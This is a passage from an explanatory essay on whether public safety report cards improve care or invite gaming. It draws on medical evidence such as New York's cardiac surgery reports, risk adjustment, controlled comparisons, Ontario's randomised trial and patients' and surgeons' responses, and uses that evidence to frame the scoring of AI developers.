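# Do public safety report cards improve AI developers' behaviour or induce gaming? The evidence from medicine

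## What is a safety report card, and how is it meant to change behaviour?

A safety report card is a published comparison of named providers or companies on quality or safety. American governments began issuing report cards on hospitals in the late 1980s, and later on individual surgeons. Several organisations now issue them on developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Report cards are meant to make those they score safer, but almost from the start people have doubted whether they do, since a hospital or company might improve its score without becoming safer.

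Medicine is the best-studied case because deaths after surgery are easy to count, hospitals record how sick each patient was beforehand, and researchers can compare American states that published their results with states that did not. Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, found 27 studies from 1991 to 2014 that measured what happened to patients once results became public, but the debate continues. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, credit publication with modest improvements in some outcomes and list the avoidance of high-risk patients among its possible harms. Rankings of leading AI developers, such as the AI Safety Index, are only a few years old and raise the same question, because a developer can earn a better grade by building safer systems or by learning what the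 graders look for.

### New York's Cardiac Surgery Reporting System

Florence Nightingale published death rates for military hospitals in 1863, but the modern practice began in New York State. In 1988 the state's health commissioner saw figures showing that rates of death and complications after heart surgery had differed widely between hospitals for years. No one could tell from the figures whether hospitals with worse results had sicker patients or gave worse care, so in 1989 the state's Department of Health set up a registry, the Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, to collect details that might explain the differences. A Cardiac Advisory Committee of practising heart surgeons, cardiologists and other specialists guided the work, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*.

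The first results, published in 1990, covered coronary artery bypass grafting (CABG) operations from 1989. CABG is open surgery that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, the Department first gave the New York Times a list that identified hospitals only by number, then named the hospitals a day later.

The Department did not release surgeons' names until it lost a lawsuit. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor’s Record of Competence?* referred to a surgeon with 17 deaths per 100 bypass patients only as "Dr. X", because the Department would not identify him. Some of his colleagues had rates below 5 per 100. Newsday sued under the state's Freedom of Information Law, won, and published surgeons' figures that December. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin,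 Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) gives an account from inside the programme. The Department had resisted because most surgeons did too few operations a year for a death rate to mean much. Doctors were furious, and the Advisory Committee voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals submit their data in a form that hid surgeons' identities. In 1992 the two sides agreed that the Department would pool three years of results and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations in a single hospital over that time.

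*Myocardial Revascularization in New York State* (Ko, Tranbaugh and colleagues, 2012) explains that hospitals must submit data every quarter to keep the state's permission to do heart procedures. For every patient, the hospital reports about 40 risk factors, such as age, diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack, along with the surgeon, the procedure and the patient's condition at discharge. The Department compares each hospital's list with a separate statewide database of discharges to catch any patients left out, and checks a sample of the entries against medical records. The early reports counted only deaths in hospital. Because hospital stays have become shorter, later reports also count deaths at home within 30 days of surgery, which the Department traces through death registries.

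The public gets the report card as a table. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) lists each hospital's number of operations and deaths, its observed and expected death rates, and a risk-adjusted rate with its margin of error. An asterisk marks a risk-adjusted rate that differs from the state's by more than chance would readily explain. A second table gives similar figures for surgeons over three years. The figures are old by the time they are published. This edition came out in February 2018, more than two years after the last operation it covers, and the hospital results for 1999 appeared in September 2002 (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, 2004).

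New York's bypass mortality fell steeply in the programme's early years, for reasons researchers still dispute, and other states set up report cards too. New Jersey began reporting in 1997, and its Department of Health says it is one of five states that have reported bypass results for both hospitals and surgeons. California's Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI) still publishes its *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft* ratings, which now cover operations done in 2024.

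### Outcome measures and process measures

A bypass death rate is an outcome measure: it scores what happened to patients. A process measure scores what the provider did, for instance how promptly a hospital gives antibiotics to patients with pneumonia, or whether a company has run a certain test or published a certain policy. (Some report cards also score structure, meaning what a provider has, such as staff and equipment.)

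Outcome measures track what patients care about, and deaths are hard to dispute. When British researchers built a risk model for heart procedures, they used deaths traced by the national statistics office as their outcome because hospitals varied so much in how fully they reported their own complications. But outcomes also depend on luck and on how ill the patients were, and where deaths are rare it takes a long time to collect enough of them to judge a provider. Process measures avoid much of this problem. The provider controls whether a patient gets an antibiotic on time, and every eligible patient supplies a data point, whereas a bypass programme may go months without a death. However, users of a process measure have to assume that the measured act leads to the result, and a surgical team can tick every box on a checklist without paying attention to it.

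### Risk adjustment

Raw death rates mislead because patients' risks differ so much. McAllister, Ludman and colleagues (2016), in *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention*, studied some 336,000 procedures in England and Wales in which doctors opened a blocked heart artery through a catheter (percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI). Of the patients in cardiogenic shock, a state in which the heart pumps too little blood, 29.3% died within 30 days, compared with 1.3% of the others. A hospital that accepts many patients in shock will therefore have a high raw death rate however skilled its doctors are.

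Risk adjustment is the statistical correction for this. It begins with a model that gives every patient a predicted risk of death. Both New York and the British group use logistic regression, which looks back over thousands of earlier patients, finds the risk factors that went with death, and attaches a weight to each. To get one patient's risk, add up the weights that apply and convert the total into a probability. McAllister and colleagues work through a 75-year-old man with diabetes who needs a fairly urgent procedure:

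- The starting value, for a patient of average age with none of the risk factors, is −6.089.
- His age is 10.2 years above the average of 64.8, which adds 0.071 × 10.2, or 0.724.
- His diabetes and the urgency of the procedure together add 1.528.
- A small correction for being both older and diabetic takes off 0.163.

The total, −4.000, is the logarithm of his odds of dying, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.80%.

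Next, add up the predicted risks of all the hospital's patients. A hundred patients like this man would contribute 1.8 expected deaths. The sum over everyone is the number of deaths the hospital would have had if its patients had fared as similar patients did across the state. The last step compares that number with what happened:

**risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate**

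Suppose a hospital does 200 bypass operations in a year and 6 of the patients die, while the statewide death rate is 2.5%. The model predicted 5 deaths based on the patients' ages and illnesses. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore 6 / 5 = 1.2, and the risk-adjusted rate is 1.2 × 2.5% = 3.0%. This equals the raw rate of 6 out of 200 because the hospital's patients were about as sick as the state's average. If they had been sicker, with 8 expected deaths, the same 6 deaths would have given an adjusted rate of 1.9%, below the statewide rate.

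The correction can reverse a comparison. In 2015 Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn had a raw bypass death rate of 3.14%, well above the 1.77% at Bellevue Hospital in Manhattan. But Maimonides had the sickest patients in the state by the model's reckoning, with an expected rate of 2.28% against Bellevue's 0.95%. After adjustment Maimonides came out at 2.14% and Bellevue at 2.89%. (Neither differed reliably from the state's 1.56%.)

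New York refits its model for each report, so the ratio measures a hospital against how the state's hospitals did in that same period. If every hospital halved its deaths, every ratio would stay the same, and only the statewide rate at the end of the formula would show the improvement. If nobody refits the model, the standard can become too easy to meet. The model that McAllister and colleagues set out to replace, built on patients from 2001 to 2003, had come to overstate the risk of major complications affecting the heart or the brain's blood supply, which made everyone's results look better than they were.

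The other is that the model can use only what the hospital writes down. McAllister and colleagues left out a measure of how strongly the heart pumps, partly because half the records lacked it. Where an entry for diabetes or kidney disease was blank, they assumed that the patient did not have the condition. If two hospitals had identical patients and the same number of deaths, the one with fuller records would therefore have more expected deaths and a better score. The New York State Department of Health says that an adjusted rate may not reflect the quality of care, partly because hospitals code risk factors differently. It makes hospitals correct serious coding errors when it finds them.

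### The role of chance

The difference between 3.0% and 2.5% at the hospital with 6 deaths where the model predicted 5 may be due to chance alone. Even at a hospital of exactly average skill, the number of deaths varies from year to year. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard description of how counts of rare, independent events vary, about 38% of average hospitals with 5 expected deaths would have 6 or more.

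New York deals with this by printing a 95% confidence interval, the range of rates consistent with the data. For the example hospital, the range runs from about 1.1% to 6.5%. The Department flags a hospital only if the whole range lies above or below the statewide rate, so a hospital with 5 expected deaths needs at least 11 actual deaths to be flagged as high. This rule protects average hospitals but misses some bad ones. A hospital whose true death rate was twice the expected rate would reach 11 deaths in only about 42% of years. Pooling three years of data raises the chance of flagging it to almost 90%, but the hospital may have changed its surgeons since the oldest results.

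The real tables are noisier than the example. In 2015 New York's 38 bypass hospitals had 130 deaths, an average of fewer than four each. Montefiore's Moses campus in the Bronx lost none of its 176 patients, yet its result was not statistically distinguishable from the state average. No hospital was marked for low mortality, and only University Hospital in Brooklyn was marked for high mortality. Six of its 36 patients died, when the model had predicted less than one death. An average hospital would have a year like that about once in 8,000, so luck is a poor explanation.

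Surgeons were named only if they had done at least 200 operations over three years, which Chassin and colleagues believed would give stable death rates. At a death rate of 2.5%, 200 operations mean 5 expected deaths, as in the example above. Chance alone could therefore put a surgeon with just over 200 operations well above or below the average. The first newspaper stories ignored this problem and ranked hospitals on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, which Chassin and colleagues complained were neither statistically nor clinically meaningful.

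### How a score might improve care, and how it might not

Researchers usually describe three ways a published score can improve care. Campanella and colleagues credit the first two, selection and change, to Donald Berwick and co-authors, and the third, reputation, to Judith Hibbard and co-authors.

Selection works through the market. Patients, or the doctors who refer them, choose the better providers, and the poor ones lose business until they improve. Even if the poor ones never improve, the average patient gains because more people are treated by good providers. For selection to work, however, patients have to see the scores, understand them, and have a choice of hospital and the time to make it, and scores from two or three years ago have to reflect care today. Few of these conditions hold in an emergency such as a heart attack.

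The audience for the change route is the profession itself. Surgeons who see that their patients die more often than expected want to know why, and they correct the faults they find. The Department, judging its own programme, says that this happened in New York. It reports that many hospitals traced poor results to particular steps in their care and changed those steps, and that members of the Advisory Committee visited some hospitals and advised them to bring in outside consultants. This route does not require publication. A confidential letter to the hospital might work as well, and any test of public report cards has to account for that possibility.

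Hibbard and her co-authors proposed the reputation route after finding the first two routes rather weak. On this route, a poor performer improves to protect its name, whether or not it loses patients. The score must be public, and outsiders must be able to tell at a glance who did badly. Hospitals can also use good scores to promote themselves. In *Northwell cardiac surgery, cardiology programs rank among New York's best*, the hospital group Northwell Health advertised that its Lenox Hill Hospital was the only one in the state to earn the Department's double asterisk for low mortality in a type of valve replacement.

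The routes differ in how much they tempt surgeons to distort the figure. A surgeon who wants to learn from a private figure has no reason to distort it, but one who stands to lose patients or reputation benefits from a better figure even if care has not improved. The adjusted rate drops when observed deaths fall, but also when expected deaths rise. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, and medical researchers have looked for three perverse responses in particular.

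Case avoidance means refusing or diverting hard cases because they may worsen a published score. Cutler and colleagues regard it as a danger wherever hospitals expect treating high-risk patients to hurt their score. Upcoding means recording cases as more severe than they are, which raises expected deaths and lowers the adjusted death rate without any change in care. The third response is to shift effort from what the score leaves out to what it measures. Deaths after bypass surgery, for example, may actually fall while patients whose results nobody publishes get less attention.

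## Did care get better where outcomes were published?

Deaths after bypass surgery fell quickly in New York once the state began to measure them. In 1994 Edward Hannan and colleagues reported on all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery and no other major heart operation in the state's 30 bypass hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in hospital fell by about a fifth, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues believed the state's programme played a significant part in the decline.

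The adjusted fall is twice the raw one because hospitals recorded patients as increasingly sick over the period. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the average patient's predicted risk of death rose by about a third between 1989 and 1992. Surgeons may well have been taking on harder cases, but fuller record-keeping produces the same pattern, and New York's hospitals had a new reason to keep fuller records. The real improvement probably lies between a fifth and two fifths.

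### Regression to the mean

In *New York State's Cardiac Surgery Reporting System* (1994), Hannan and colleagues sorted the hospitals into thirds by their adjusted death rates in 1989 and looked at the same groups again in 1992. The rate fell from 2.72% to 2.19% in the best third, from 4.24% to 2.51% in the middle third, and from 7.12% to 2.77% in the worst third. By 1992 the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The number of operations in each group had hardly changed, so patients had not moved to the better hospitals. The hospitals with the worst records seem to have made the greatest effort to improve.

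Some of that catching up would have happened anyway, because of regression to the mean. A group of hospitals picked for bad results in one year will include some that were merely unlucky, and those will usually do better the next time.

A rough calculation shows how much chance could matter. The average New York hospital did about 480 of these operations a year and lost about 17 patients. In a typical year, chance alone moves that number of deaths up or down by about 4. If all 30 hospitals had been equally good, with an adjusted death rate of 4.17%, and had been ranked on a single year's results, the worst third would still have shown a rate of about 5.3% and the best third about 3.1%. At the next count, both rates would have moved back towards 4.17% without any hospital changing anything.

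The real groups were further apart than that, so the hospitals probably did differ in quality. Luck accounts for perhaps one point of the more than four-point fall in the worst group's death rate, or somewhat more if many of its hospitals were small, because chance moves the rates of small hospitals more. The best group's death rate fell by a fifth, although regression to the mean should have raised it, so something was making bypass surgery safer across the whole state.

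### Comparisons with places that did not publish

Deaths in New York might have fallen without the report card, because surgical technique and intensive care were improving everywhere. The useful comparison is between New York and places without a public report. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, to make this comparison. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of bypass patients who died within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and by 19% in the country as a whole. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted rate of any state.

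More than half of New York's fall therefore matches the national trend. For every 100 deaths expected at the 1987 rate, New York would have had 81 if it had followed the national trend. It had 67, which is 17% fewer. That is the best evidence in favour of the New York programme, but it may overstate the effect of publication. The comparison starts in 1987, two years before the state collected any data and three before it published any. It also reflects the combined effect of the registry, the private discussions with hospitals, the visits by outside experts and the newspaper tables.

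Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont tried most of those measures without the newspaper tables. A programme gave all 23 heart surgeons in the three states their own results in confidence, trained them in quality improvement and sent them to watch one another's teams at work. In *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality associated with coronary artery bypass* (1996), the Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group followed 6,488 operations after the programme and counted 74 fewer deaths than its risk model predicted, a reduction of 24%. The group had no outside region for comparison, so part of the reduction presumably reflects the national trend that also helped New York. Still, the surgeons made gains similar in size to New York's without a public ranking.

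Massachusetts is harder for defenders of publication to explain, because deaths after bypass surgery fell there without statewide outcome reporting. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found that mortality in the state's 12 bypass hospitals fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994. After risk adjustment, the reductions from 1990 were 35% by 1992 and 42% by 1994, about what New York had achieved over a similar period. However, Massachusetts started from a higher rate, which left more room to improve, and its figures came from administrative records, whereas New York had a clinical registry. Ghali and colleagues also compared unadjusted Medicare trends in the states and the whole country, and judged them generally similar. That is in some tension with the gap that Peterson and colleagues measured. When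 mortality is falling in all the places compared, the choice of years and comparison states can decide whether New York stands out.

Later data are slightly more favourable to the programmes. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) compared five regions that had public reports or formal improvement programmes with the rest of the United States from 1994 to 1999. After risk adjustment, the odds of death were 21% lower in the five regions together and 34% lower in New York. These differences do not show that the programmes reduced deaths, and New York differs in other ways, such as requiring hospitals to have state permission to do heart procedures. New Jersey provides stronger evidence, because it was the only region to begin its programme during those six years and the only one with a significant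 reduction in the odds of death over the period. The timing is consistent with an effect of the programme, but this is only one state, and a state may start a programme because its recent results look bad, so regression to the mean could again explain the improvement.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of publication from that of private feedback. Ontario comes closest, because the province gave hospitals their bypass results in confidence for five years before making such results public. *Public versus private institutional performance reporting* (Guru, Fremes and colleagues, 2006) covered 67,693 patients across the change. The adjusted 30-day death rate fell by 29% between the years without reporting (1991 to 1993) and the years of confidential reporting (1994 to 1998), but it did not fall further in the years of public reporting (1999 to 2001).

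Two findings make it more likely that the confidential reports helped reduce deaths. Deaths fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada during the confidential years, and the rate of return to hospital within 30 days, which the reports did not disclose, did not improve. Guru and colleagues concluded that private disclosure was enough in a public system where hospitals hardly compete for patients. That conclusion is limited because the confidential reports came before publication. By 1999 hospitals had had five years to make the easy corrections, and three years is a short time in which to detect a small further gain. A place that begins publishing without earlier confidential reports might gain more than Ontario did.

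### Cleveland's falling death rates

Heart surgery suits report cards unusually well because it has one well-defined operation and a good registry. The Cleveland Health Quality Choice programme in Ohio covered more common reasons for hospital stays, such as pneumonia, stroke and heart failure. A coalition of businesses, hospitals and physicians shared risk-adjusted death rates and published them twice a year, according to *Published reports of in-hospital deaths for certain conditions*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Early results looked good. One study of 1992 and 1993 found that the death rate from heart failure fell by half a percentage point every six months.

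Clough, Engler and colleagues (2002) then compared Cleveland with the rest of Ohio in *Lack of Relationship Between the Cleveland Health Quality Choice Project and Decreased Inpatient Mortality*. The hospital death rate had fallen by 0.218 percentage points every six months in Cleveland and by 0.188 elsewhere in Ohio, where patients had no such report. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Clough was not a neutral party. When the Cleveland Clinic and its related hospitals left the programme, Clough argued in *Cleveland Clinic, related hospitals pull out of report-card project* that national improvements in care might explain the results.

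David Baker and colleagues (2002) found a different problem with the reported improvement. They followed 91,539 Medicare patients in Cleveland from 1991 to 1997 and counted deaths after discharge as well as deaths in hospital. Hospital death rates fell for four of the six conditions, by as much as 4.8 percentage points for pneumonia, but death rates between discharge and the thirtieth day rose for five of the six. When the two were combined, the 30-day death rate fell significantly only for heart failure and chronic lung disease, by about 1.5 percentage points each, and it rose by 4.3 points for stroke.

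Hospital stays were getting shorter in those years, so the shift does not prove that anyone sent dying patients home to protect a score. But it means that a falling count of hospital deaths can be misleading. New York's early reports had the same weakness because they also counted only deaths in hospital. The comparison by Peterson and colleagues, however, counted all deaths within 30 days of surgery, so earlier discharge cannot account for New York's lead over the rest of the country.

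### Ontario's randomised trial

A state that chooses to publish outcomes may differ from its neighbours in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove. Random assignment deals with this problem, and *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) describes a randomised trial in Ontario, known as EFFECT. The researchers invited all 86 hospital organisations in the province that treated at least 15 heart attack patients a year, and all of them agreed to take part.

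The report card used only process measures. Twelve measured heart attack care (for example, whether the patient got aspirin within six hours of arrival) and six measured heart failure care (for example, whether staff weighed the patient daily). Tu and colleagues employed nurses to travel to the hospitals and read the patients' charts. This was expensive, but they chose it so that hospitals could not game the data.

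The researchers then randomly split the hospitals into two groups. They published the scores of 44 hospitals in January 2004, at a press conference whose coverage reached an estimated 12 million Canadians, and those of the other 42 in September 2005. The nurses collected data on nearly 16,000 patients treated from April 2004 to March 2005, when only the first group's scores were public. Five hospitals dropped out during the study.

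| | Early publication: before → after | Delayed publication: before → after | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack care, 12 measures combined | 57.4% → 65.6% | 56.5% → 63.6% | +1.5 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Heart failure care, 6 measures combined | 54.8% → 54.6% | 51.8% → 53.6% | +0.6 (−4.5 to 5.7) |
| Beta-blocker within 12 hours of arrival, after a heart attack | 28.3% → 73.7% | 32.2% → 71.3% | +3.1 (−5.8 to 12.1) |
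| Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack | 11.7% → 9.8% | 12.2% → 12.2% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Deaths within a year, heart failure | 32.6% → 30.3% | 33.2% → 32.9% | −2.8 (−6.0 to 0.5) |

The first two rows give the main result, which is that publishing scores had no significant effect. The beta-blocker row shows why so many weaker studies find one. The share of patients who promptly got these drugs, which slow the heart, rose from 28% to 74% in the hospitals with published scores, and almost as much in the hospitals still waiting for publication. Anyone looking only at the first group would have credited the report card with the improvement.

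The trial may have understated the effect of publication. The press coverage also reached the waiting hospitals, and 47% of them told the researchers that they had started improving heart attack care in response, compared with 73% of the hospitals in the published group. The scores described care that was about three to five years old. The researchers published each hospital's baseline scores only once, and the follow-up began only three months after the press conference. The intervals are also consistent with a gain of up to about five percentage points.

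The results for deaths are harder to interpret. The 30-day death rate after a heart attack was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, a reduction of about a fifth, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Tu and colleagues made ten comparisons of death rates, counting subgroups. These overlap heavily, since patients who die within 30 days also count as dead at one year. All ten favoured the early group and four reached significance, but the overlap makes this weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. Tu and colleagues had also chosen the two combined process scores, not death rates, as their main outcomes in advance.

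It is also odd for deaths to fall by a fifth when the measured treatments hardly changed relative to the other group. Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local changes added up. Ten hospitals, for example, began letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without first consulting a specialist. That is possible, and it would mean the published measures missed what mattered most. A finding this close to the threshold for statistical significance needs a second trial before anyone bases policy on it. Even if confirmed, the finding would not settle the value of publicity, because the early hospitals also received their scores privately, and sooner than the others.

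### Why the reviews disagree

Two systematic reviews have summarised this evidence. In 2016, Campanella and colleagues pooled ten studies of death rates and found a relative risk of 0.85 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.92), meaning 15% fewer deaths with public reporting. Cochrane's *Impact of public release of performance data* (2018) was much less positive. It concluded that publication may make little or no difference to patients' choices or providers' performance, and may slightly improve some patient outcomes. It rated the certainty of all these findings as low.

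The reviews disagree mostly because they included different studies. Campanella and colleagues accepted before-and-after comparisons, which made up 14 of their 27 studies. Nine of those 14 reported a benefit. Of the 12 studies that compared hospitals with and without public reporting over the same period, only four reported one. The remaining study used both designs. We would expect this difference if part of the apparent benefit came from medicine improving generally, and Campanella and colleagues themselves warn that before-and-after studies may overstate the effect for this reason.

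Hospital Compare is a federal website that publishes scores for hospitals across the United States. One team found that heart attack deaths fell by 0.6 percentage points from 2004 to 2006, after the site began. A second team took into account that deaths were already falling before the site existed. It found no faster decline for heart attack or pneumonia, but a modest reduction of about 8% for heart failure.

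Campanella and colleagues report that 99% of the variation between the ten results is not due to chance, so the pooled figure of 0.85 is an average over programmes that probably had quite different effects. They also count the Ontario bypass study as a success for public reporting, although all of the improvement came while the reports were confidential.

The result for their subgroup of four same-period comparisons is even stranger. It shows 9% fewer deaths (a relative risk of 0.91), yet none of the four teams had found a clear reduction in overall deaths from public reporting. One team compared artery-opening procedures in New York and Michigan. The death rate was far lower in New York, at 0.83% against 1.54%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were. The pooled estimate may have used raw death counts, which would bring such differences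 back.

At least one controlled study in the collection had a positive result. Hollenbeak and co-authors (2008) compared patients in Pennsylvania, which had intensive public reporting, with similar patients elsewhere. Across six conditions, the odds of dying in hospital were 10% to 28% lower in Pennsylvania from 1997 to 1999 and 21% to 41% lower from 2000 to 2003. However, these figures cover only deaths in hospital, the measure that misled people in Cleveland.

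The Cochrane review included only trials, controlled before-and-after studies and interrupted time series (which test whether a trend changes when a policy starts). Twelve studies qualified, four of which randomised groups such as hospitals. They differed too much in setting and in what they measured for the review to calculate an average. Its hint of better outcomes comes from five studies covering about 315,000 hospital stays. The review's inclusion rules are the better ones for a question about cause, but they leave few studies to draw on. None of the 12 studies provided evidence on adverse effects, so the review does not show that harms are absent.

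*Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* (Mullen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 501,763 stroke patients treated in 2021 at 2,423 American hospitals, about two thirds of which had volunteered to publish their scores on seven process measures. Patients at the publishing hospitals received every recommended treatment 95.2% of the time, against 92.3% elsewhere, and a smaller difference remained after adjustment. The rate of death in hospital did not differ. Slightly more patients at the publishing hospitals could walk unaided when they left, but slightly more also either died or went to hospice care.

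Even the better process scores may not be a result of publication, because good hospitals had less to fear from publishing and were more likely to volunteer. Of the hospitals that volunteered, 76% had won an award for the quality of their stroke care in 2018, before the scheme existed, compared with 38% of the others.

South Korea published scores for heart attack care until 2012, and there too process measures improved more clearly than survival. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care in Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction*, found that the share of patients whose blocked artery was reopened in time rose by 14 percentage points from 2007 to 2012. That measure applies to the type of heart attack that needs the fastest treatment. Between 2009 and 2012, deaths from that type did not change, while deaths from the other main type fell. Nearly every large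 hospital took part, so the study had no comparison group. Leivaditis and colleagues' favourable verdict on heart surgery is an informed opinion from a narrative review, which made no new measurements, pooled no results and did not formally check for bias.

### The size of the average effect

The evidence supports a small average benefit at most. New York had 17% fewer deaths among older bypass patients relative to the national trend, which is about the largest effect that could reasonably be credited to its programme. At a death rate of 3.5%, that would save about six lives in every thousand operations. A benefit of that size is well worth having, but New York's programme is the most celebrated one, and the figure includes the effect of anything else that set the state apart. Massachusetts did about as well without a statewide report, Cleveland did no better than the rest of Ohio, and the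 federal website changed outcomes for one condition out of three. The average effect across programmes is probably well below 17% and could be zero.

The case for publishing results, rather than only measuring them, is weaker still. Deaths after bypass surgery fell substantially in both Northern New England and Ontario when surgeons or hospitals received their results in private, and fell no further in Ontario when the results were also made public. On this evidence, someone who wanted only to reduce these deaths could defend keeping the reports confidential.

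All the bypass figures are also limited to patients whom a surgeon agreed to operate on. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) examined the effects of the New York and Pennsylvania report cards more broadly and found worse health outcomes, particularly among sicker patients.

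## Who responds to a published score: patients or the providers themselves?

The hospitals with New York's worst bypass surgery results improved the most between 1989 and 1992 without losing patients to better hospitals, so lost business probably did not drive the improvement. The most likely causes are surgeons' professional pride and hospitals' concern for their reputations.

### Patients' choice of surgeon and hospital

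New York's patients had good reason to use the report card. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that patients who picked a top performer from the latest available report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*, a news report on the study, gives adjusted death rates of 1.58% for patients of the best tenth of surgeons and 3.20% for patients of the worst tenth. The scores predicted later results even though they were years old when the state published them. Yet hospitals did not gain market share after good scores or lose it after bad ones.

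Two other New York studies did find some movement of patients. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004), in *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities*, compared the surgeons chosen by 13,078 Medicare patients before and after the state first published surgeons' death rates in December 1991. They split each surgeon's rate into a part that patients and their doctors could have guessed beforehand, from facts such as the surgeon's hospital and years of experience, and a part that was new information.

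Before publication, the hidden part did not significantly affect patients' choices. Afterwards, each extra percentage point of unexpected mortality cut the odds that a patient would choose the surgeon by about 6%. A surgeon who would otherwise do 100 of these operations a year would lose about six patients. Patients also began to give less weight to a surgeon's years of experience, as if they now had better information.

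The gains went mainly to patients from better-educated areas. In the least educated areas, the new information had no detectable effect, and after publication patients there became more likely to be treated by surgeons whose results looked poor. Mukamel and colleagues suspect that better-informed patients had filled the good surgeons' schedules.

Cutler and colleagues studied hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first flagged a hospital for high mortality, the hospital did 4.9 fewer bypass operations a month, about 10% of the average hospital's volume. The estimate is imprecise (the true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly ten), and the effect was no longer statistically significant after the first year. Hospitals flagged for low mortality did not clearly benefit.

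The patients whom flagged hospitals lost were mostly the healthier ones, who have more time to shop around. This suggests that patients or their cardiologists chose to go elsewhere, although Cutler and colleagues could not rule out that surgeons at these hospitals did fewer routine operations. Adjusted mortality at the flagged hospitals averaged 3.8% before the flag and fell by 1.2 percentage points in the year after it, though some of that fall is probably regression to the mean.

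These findings can be reconciled with Jha and Epstein's. The state flags very few hospitals, so a temporary 10% loss at those few might not show up in a comparison of the whole ranking. Patients seem to react a little to a clear warning and hardly at all to finer differences in the table.

### Surgeons who stopped operating

Jha and Epstein found a much larger response among surgeons. After the release of a report card, 20% of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass operations in New York, compared with 5% of the others. This would raise the average quality of care even if no patient ever read the report.

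It is unclear how many surgeons left because of their scores. The 31 who left had a median age of 61, and some would have retired anyway. Of the 18 who answered survey questions, 10 said the report card had not influenced their decision, though a surgeon with a poor score might be reluctant to admit that it had. Not every departure protected patients, since nine of the 25 surgeons Jha and Epstein traced were still doing bypass surgery outside New York.

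The state may also have driven out some good surgeons, since bad luck alone can put an average surgeon near the bottom of the table. The Commonwealth Fund (2006) quotes Epstein's warning that labelling the wrong doctors as poor performers is "extraordinarily disruptive".

### Surgeons who learned where they stood

Surgeons might improve because they fear losing patients or because they dislike learning they are worse than their peers. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to separate these motives in Pennsylvania, where the first widely available surgeon report card came out in 1998.

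Kolstad assumed that surgeons already knew how many of their patients had died, but not how many an average surgeon would have lost. A surgeon who loses 3 in every 100 patients is a little below the state's average of 3.4. But if the risk model predicts that an average surgeon would have lost only 2 in every 100 of the same patients, the adjusted rate is 5.1%, and the surgeon learns that the patients were easier than they had seemed. For another surgeon with the same raw rate and typical patients, the adjusted rate is close to the raw one, so that surgeon learns little. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how much new information each surgeon received. The gap had no visible relation to later changes in the surgeon's number of patients, so any response to it was probably not a response to demand.

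Kolstad measured the incentive created by patient demand with a model of how patients choose surgeons, based on distance, past death rates and report card ratings. He ran the model with patients' preferences from before and after publication to estimate how many patients each surgeon stood to gain or lose. Those who stood to lose patients would lose an average of 1.3 out of about 30 a quarter. That would cost the surgeon and the hospital a combined $35,000 or so a year, so the financial motive was not trivial.

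Kolstad then estimated how much each motive contributed to the fall in adjusted mortality between 1994–95 and 2000. The response to demand accounted for 0.12 percentage points and the response to news for 0.45, almost four times as much. Surgeons further behind the best colleague at their own hospital also improved more, which fits the idea that they compared themselves with their peers.

The ratio is less certain than it looks. Surgeons who got the worst news improved by about 0.6 points more than those who got none, after adjustment for their starting death rates. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 2.5 points, so the result depends heavily on how well the adjustment removes regression to the mean. Kolstad also had no direct evidence of what surgeons believed before 1998, and left out those who stopped operating before the second period.

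The study also doesn't show that confidential reports would be enough, because Kolstad uses "intrinsic" for every motive other than money, including a surgeon's wish to rank well in public. The four-to-one ratio is evidence against patient choice as the main route to improvement, but it doesn't separate professional pride from concern for reputation.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

An experiment in Wisconsin, reported in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003), came closer to separating those two motives. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published a safety report on 24 hospitals around Madison. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own results or no report. About nine months later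 they asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve.

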